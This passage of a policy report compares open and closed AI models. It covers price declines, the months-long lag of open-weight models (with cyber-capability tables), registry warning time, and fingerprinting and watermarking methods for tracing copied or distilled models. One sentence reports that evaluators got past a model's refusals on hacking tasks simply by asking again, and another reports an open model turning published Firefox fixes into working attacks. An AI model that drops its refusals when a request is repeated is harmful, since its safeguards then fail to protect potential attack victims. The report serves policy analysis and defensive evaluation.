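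This is the price of using a model, so it doesn't show that the compute needed for training fell 13-fold. A company can lower its price by accepting less profit, running its chips more efficiently or serving a smaller distilled model. Competition also pushes prices down. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. Estimates also vary with the tests used and the period covered. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that prices fell fivefold to tenfold a year.

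Low usage costs still help an ability spread. They make it cheaper to collect answers for distillation and let someone with a modest budget make many more attempts at a difficult task. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

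Both routes lead to models that anyone can download, so the delay between the best closed model and an equally good open one is a useful measure of how fast abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open model with the first publicly available closed model that matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

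Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure how many months open models lagged behind closed ones, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026. The average was four months when it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. It rose to six months when the open model had to have the higher score.

Other researchers measured particular skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of hacking skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models could complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built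 furniture.

| Measurement | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on network attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 months |

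The trend in the gap between open and closed models is unclear. The gap AISI measured in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025, while the gap Epoch AI measured in general capability had widened slightly from an average of three months. Estimates for a single model can also differ widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* placed DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the closed frontier on a general index, while AISI placed it five months behind on short hacking tasks and CAISI estimated about eight months overall.

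### Why the measured gap can be wrong

Secrecy makes the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers date an ability from the day a closed model goes on sale, but the developer may have been using the model internally for months by then. Some closed models never go on general sale, so the comparison leaves them out.

Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open models too, because a developer can tune a model on the test itself or on a teacher model's answers to similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Real work may differ from the public tests even more than the secret questions do. AISI also found a larger gap on network attacks, which required a model to plan and carry out dozens of steps, than on short tasks, though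 it had fewer tests of this kind and considered them weaker evidence.

Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, whereas a determined attacker would add better tools or train a model further. A closed model may also refuse to help with an attack that it could carry out, so a weaker model that complies may be more useful to a criminal. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again.

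In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a model may catch up in programming and stay behind elsewhere, so an average can hide the skill that matters. The article also distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking measures of the gap. All the figures above measure the gap backward, from today's open model to the closed model it matches. Officials want to know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one, which could be longer or shorter. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI pointed out that the speed at which open models had matched earlier systems didn't show how soon they would match those two.

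### What a registry gains from the delay

A registry can't prevent other developers from reproducing an ability, but it can give officials time to prepare. If the leading developers must report what their new models can do, the government learns of a dangerous ability before most people can get it without restrictions. The length of this warning is roughly

warning = date when an open model matches the ability − date when officials learn of it

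Suppose a developer finds in early January that its model can break into well-protected networks. It releases the model in March with safeguards, and an open model matches it six months later, in September. Officials who hear of the test result at once have eight months before the open model appears. If they learn at release, they have six, and if they then spend two months on their own tests, they have four. If the open model comes three months after release instead of six, they have five, three and one.

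How much warning officials get therefore depends on reporting rules as much as on the pace of research. California and New York receive summaries of companies' internal risk assessments every three months, so a finding could be almost three months old when an official reads it. That delay could use up all the warning time if the developer released the model soon after the test and an open model followed quickly. A duty to report the most serious test results within days would add little work for developers and preserve most of the warning time.

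Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders' better models could help defenders during this period, but software companies also have to deliver fixes quickly. In an October 2026 experiment listed by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

Extra time helps less where defence is much harder than attack. Pilz and his co-authors give the example of a model that helps design a toxic agent for which even a better model may not find a cure. They want governments to look for such abilities early and prepare ways to restrict their spread, since a few months' notice would not be enough to develop a treatment.

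Officials may have a second period to act through cloud companies, because most users have to rent servers to run the largest open models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. After that, people could use those capabilities at home, and requiring cloud companies to check their customers would no longer cover them.

The estimate fails if somebody steals the weights, because the thief gains the capability immediately. It also doesn't cover a foreign state that secretly reproduces a model. The usual gap could also change for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, and argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

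A government would do best to plan urgent repairs around the shortest plausible gap, perhaps two or three months, and use the averages for slower work such as hiring or new rules. It could also improve the estimates by having a registry record when each developer first found a dangerous ability and having testers record when an open model first matched it. Officials could then measure the gap for hacking or biology directly instead of relying on general benchmarks.

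## Recognising a copied or derived model

When an open model suddenly matches a closed one, its developer may have trained it independently, distilled it from the closed model or started from stolen weights. A government would respond differently in each case, so investigators need ways to find out where a model came from. An unaltered copy is the easiest to recognise, and a distilled model is the hardest because it may share no weights with its teacher.

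*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes fingerprints from watermarks. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has, so investigators can use it on models that are already public. A watermark is a mark that the developer must add before the model becomes public.

### Exact copies

Investigators can recognise an exact copy by its hash, the kind of short code that Shavit's scheme uses to fix a training record. They run the suspect file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and compare the result with the original's hash, so they don't need the original file. Two different files have about a 1 in 10^77 chance of sharing a hash by accident. Reading a one-terabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes about eight minutes, and Hugging Face already calculates hashes for the large files it stores.

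Hashes can't measure similarity, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Comparing them identifies a file uploaded again under a new name, but misses models that someone has trained further, compressed or merged, and even the same weights saved in a different file format.

### Comparing the weights

If investigators have the weights of both models, they can compare them directly. Training normally starts from random numbers, and two separate runs almost never end with similar weights, even on the same data. Later changes to a copied model usually leave much of the original pattern in place.

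Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, describe a very simple comparison. A language model has dozens of layers, and each layer contains four large tables of weights for attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the others. The test has four steps:

1. For each table, calculate the standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers are spread.
2. Put the results in order of layer, which gives four curves for each model.
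3. Rescale the curves so that only their shapes matter, and stretch the shorter ones if the models have different numbers of layers.
4. Calculate the correlation between matching curves. A value of 1 means that the shapes are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

This reduces a 48-layer model to 192 numbers. The result is a similarity score, so someone still has to decide what score is high enough to be suspicious.

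Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate a probability instead. Their method usually starts with the embedding table, which gives each token its own list of numbers. It finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. For unrelated models, the best rotation should be random. For related ones, each column of one table should line up with a single column of the other. The method adds up how well the columns line up to get a number *c*, and then estimates

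p ≈ *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

where *n* is the number of columns and p is an upper limit on the chance that unrelated models would match so well.

In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein took a small Qwen model with 896 columns, removed its embedding table and trained it with a different way of dividing text into tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, for which the formula gives a value above 1, so there was no evidence of a link. After 12 billion tokens, the new table had adapted to the old weights in the rest of the model, which raised *c* to 325.9 and lowered p to about 10^−20,800.

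Such a tiny number rules out coincidence, provided that unrelated models line up at random, but it doesn't show who copied whom. Two models would also match if both came from a third, or if their developers started training from the same random numbers. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet determine which models descend from which.

The comparison can sometimes show which parts of a model a developer reused. It correctly found that SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built from the smaller Mistral-7B, contained Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. It also matched Meta's Llama-3.2-1B to the larger Llama model that Meta had cut down to make it. It found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

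### How well the tests survive changes

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark called LeaFBench to compare eight tests under the same conditions. It contains 149 versions of seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. The versions include fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled models, as well as models running with special instructions or access to outside documents. Each test compared all 149 versions with 13 possible sources, making 1,937 comparisons.

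The middle columns below give the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen derived model higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the share of derived models that a test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

| What the test compares | Further training | Compression | Merging | Distillation | Caught at 1% false alarms |
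|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (two methods) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 94–99% |
| Internal activity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 63% |
| Gradients | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Answers (four methods) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.57 | 23–36% |

An internal-activity test gives both models the same text and compares the numbers that pass between their layers. A gradient test compares how each model's weights would change in response to the same training example. Both tests need the model file, but they did worse than comparing the weights directly. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because giving unrelated models the same text makes them behave alike.

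LeaFBench counts a model as derived only if it inherited weights, so the distillation column shows whether a test could recognise a student's original weights after distillation, not whether it could identify the teacher.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because most pairs in the benchmark are unrelated. If the seven families were of equal size, a test that labelled every pair unrelated would be right about 86% of the time. One of the answer-based tests was right in 89% of comparisons but detected only 36% of derived models at the 1% false-alarm rate.

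Newer methods of comparing models' weights have achieved perfect test scores. Zhang and Goldstein's method made no errors on LeaFBench. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) correctly classified 60 pairs of models as related and 90 as unrelated, taking less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. According to an earlier version of *AWM*, the related pairs included models that developers had pruned, expanded or trained on up to 5.5 trillion more tokens. That is over a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch.

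These scores mostly come from models modified in ordinary ways. Someone trying to hide a model's origin might make more unusual changes, and Zhang and Goldstein accept that some could escape their method. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *SeedPrints* that most studies test models after fine-tuning, when detection is considerably easier, and may give a false sense of safety.

### Pangu and Qwen

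A 2025 dispute showed how hard it can be to settle an accusation of copying with a similarity score. Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June. On 4 July, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper in which Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations between the two models' attention curves averaged 0.927. Most other pairs of models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

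Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying that it had developed and trained the model independently and that Pangu was not based on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had used other open-source code according to the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That could explain the notice, since a company can reuse another's programs without using its weights, but it does not explain the correlation.

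The correlation was strong evidence but not proof. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached 0.9, and the paper compared only 12 models, too few to show how often unrelated models score above 0.92. The accuser was anonymous, and The Decoder reported that the analysis was later deleted from GitHub. The method did well when Shao and colleagues tested it on LeaFBench, catching 99% of derived models at a 1% false-alarm rate. But none of LeaFBench's base models came from Pangu's developer, and all were much smaller than Pangu. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

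A training record like the one in Shavit's scheme could have helped settle the matter. If Huawei had shown a neutral examiner copies of the weights from early in training, the examiner could have checked whether the weights began as random numbers or already resembled Qwen's.

### Comparing answers

If a company offers a model only as an online service, investigators can't see its weights and have to compare its answers with those of the suspected original. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same short, random prompts and record the next token that each produces. They also test control models, which are similar in purpose but known not to be the source. They conclude that the model was derived from the suspected original only if it agrees with that original significantly more often than with every control.

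Suppose a suspect model's answers match the suspected original's on 40% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 33%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 10,000, so it is good evidence of a link. If the figures were 35% and 33%, the gap would arise by chance about one time in six. With 10,000 prompts, though, the same two-point gap would be significant.

More prompts can cause more false accusations, because two unrelated models may agree slightly more than usual if they learned from similar text, and a large enough test will detect that. With 3,000 prompts, Nikolić and colleagues found 80% to 90% of the true links among more than 600 small models, and 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real. With fewer prompts, they missed more links but made fewer false accusations.

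The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls chosen at random, just 55% of the reported links were real in a set of general-purpose models, and less than 10% were real in a more varied set. For example, two medical models will seem suspiciously similar if all the controls are general chatbots.

These results look much better than the 23% to 36% that answer-based tests caught on LeaFBench, but the studies aren't directly comparable. LeaFBench did not test this method, and it used larger models under more varied conditions. Nikolić and colleagues assumed nobody was trying to avoid detection. In their larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derived, so a reported link was more likely to be real than on a website where copies are rare.

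Two newer methods may improve on this. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2026) uses prompts chosen to bring out a base model's particular preferences, and reports high detection rates with almost no false alarms on about 700 variants of five models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to possible answers. It ranked the right parent first for all 22 suspect models and separated parents from unrelated families perfectly, but was less reliable at telling parents apart from their close relatives. The method also needs access to these probabilities, which many online services don't reveal.

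A developer that kept its training records can also use them to test whether a suspect model derives from its own. Models tend to memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether the suspect model's recall follows the order of the original model's training data. Developers usually shuffle the data at random, so an independently trained model's recall should not follow that order.

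### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Unusual mistakes shared by two models can be stronger evidence of copying than thousands of matching ordinary answers. On 29 May 2024, a group that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Within days, other users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest. Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) reports that a GitHub user found the same structure and configuration file in both. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the code differed partly in variable names and that both models used the same tokenizer, including special symbols ModelBest had added.

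ModelBest then tested both models on Chinese characters from the Warring States period, more than 2,000 years ago. Its researchers had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and had never published the data. Llama3-V could read them, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. Two good models might both learn to read a character correctly, but they are unlikely to make the same errors on data that only one developer has.

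The two students apologised within a week of the release and admitted that their architecture was "very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. This case was easier to settle than Pangu's because several kinds of evidence agreed and the students did not contest them. Settling it also depended on luck, because ModelBest had unpublished data on a very rare skill.

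### Marks that the developer inserts

A developer can create such evidence deliberately by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret question. The developer can then test a suspected copy by asking the question and checking for the answer, which requires only ordinary access to the service. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) describes two earlier versions of this method. One uses eight questions made of random characters and counts a single correct reply as a match. The other uses 1,024 ordinary questions with unusual answers and requires a certain number of matches.

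An owner also has to show that it didn't find a convenient question after seeing the suspect model. Russinovich et al. (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, use a hash to choose the answer to each question, so the owner can't pick the pairs freely. They report that the mark survives fine-tuning.

Gloaguen et al. instead spread the mark through all of a model's answers on one subject or in one language, such as French. A statistical watermark like this can use a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves, one of which the model picks slightly more often. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 from that half, and the chance of it containing 130 or more is about 1 in 90,000. No single answer looks odd to a reader, and a longer text gives stronger evidence.

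*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* reports that this mark survives all common kinds of deployment. The paper repeats the check five times for each marked model and gives the share that succeed, so a model's score can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. That is enough to compare methods, but a court would want a more precise error rate.

A developer can also trace a leak to a particular customer by giving each early customer a copy with a different mark. Mistral had watermarked the copy of its model that leaked as Miqu. A secret question is much less useful once the owner has revealed it to prove a case. The extra training must also leave the model's abilities intact. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends checking this by comparing the marked and unmarked versions on a wide range of tasks.

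### Traces of a teacher

None of the weight comparisons can identify a distilled model's teacher if the student started with different weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of starting weights and two sets of data. Their test linked the models that had the same starting weights, but not those that shared only training data. If a company trained its own model on Claude's answers, comparing that model's weights with Claude's would therefore not reveal it.

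A model's answers are also weak evidence of its origin. The web is full of chatbot text, so a model may call itself ChatGPT or Claude even if its developer never queried either one. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

The teacher's developer can prepare for distillation by watermarking all its model's answers. A student that trains on enough of them starts to favour the same tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). With access to the student's weights, they could detect a signal that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The signal was weaker when the watermark was less robust or less of the training text carried it.

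This is good evidence that a student learned from watermarked text, but the student's developer may have bought the text or found it online rather than collecting it directly from the teacher. To show who collected it, investigators would still need account records like those Anthropic used.

### Searching two million models

A search for copies has the same problem with false alarms as a search for training runs, but on a larger scale. Suppose that a hosting site has two million models, of which 500 are copies of a leaked model. A test catches 95% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models:

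true alarms = 500 × 0.95 = 475

false alarms = 1,999,500 × 0.01 ≈ 20,000

Only about 2% of the flagged models would be copies. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,200 for even half of them to be copies.

Existing benchmarks are too small to show that a test is that good. If a test makes no errors on n unrelated pairs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Zeng and colleagues' 90 unrelated pairs therefore can't rule out a rate of 3%, which would mean 60,000 false alarms on the site. Even if all 1,937 comparisons in LeaFBench had been between unrelated models, a test with a perfect score could still raise about 3,100 false alarms there. To show a rate below 1 in 4,200, researchers would need about 12,600 unrelated pairs.

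A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it catches 99% of the remaining copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other remaining models, about 470 copies and 20 other models would still be flagged. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Two weight comparisons might both wrongly flag a model because of a shared ancestor, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence.

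The site could also compare weights from the start, since it has all the files. At 30 seconds each, comparing two million models with one original would take one graphics card almost two years, but 100 cards could do it in a week. Very large models would take longer. The site could skip models that were too different in size or design to be plausible copies.

Even a perfect weight comparison would not show whether a model was derived without permission. A search for relatives of Qwen would find more than 150,000 models, and most of their makers had permission to use Qwen. A match with a model whose weights were never public is much more suspicious.

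### What a registry would need to store

An official who finds a suspicious model needs something to compare it with. Anyone can download the original if it is an open-weight model, but if it is closed, the registry would have to hold a reference or the developer would have to run the comparison itself.

| Test | What the registry would store | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | A hash of each file | Almost nothing |
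| Simple weight comparison | A few hundred numbers | The number of layers |
| Detailed weight comparison | Whole tables of weights | Part of the model |
| Comparison of answers | Prompts and the model's replies | Little, if the model is already on sale |
| Inserted mark | Secret questions and answers, or a watermark key | How to recognise the mark |

Hashes and a simple weight fingerprint would be the best place to start, because they are small and reveal little. A weight fingerprint usually survives further training, so one entry could cover much of a model family. The registry could ask developers to keep the more sensitive material themselves and submit only a hash of it, as in Shavit's scheme.

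Officials would also need to know that the reference was genuine. A dishonest developer could submit numbers from a different model, and nobody could check them without seeing the weights. An inspector could calculate the fingerprint on the developer's premises and take away only the result.

McKernon and colleagues' registry design has no field for fingerprints, and New York's registration form covers only the company. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to file a hash or fingerprint of their weights. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content as such in a machine-readable form, but the mark doesn't have to show which model produced the content.

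The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Its model documentation form calls for evidence of a model's authenticity, where available, and suggests a secure hash if the developer distributes the files. But the Code is voluntary, and developers keep the form themselves until the AI Office asks for it.
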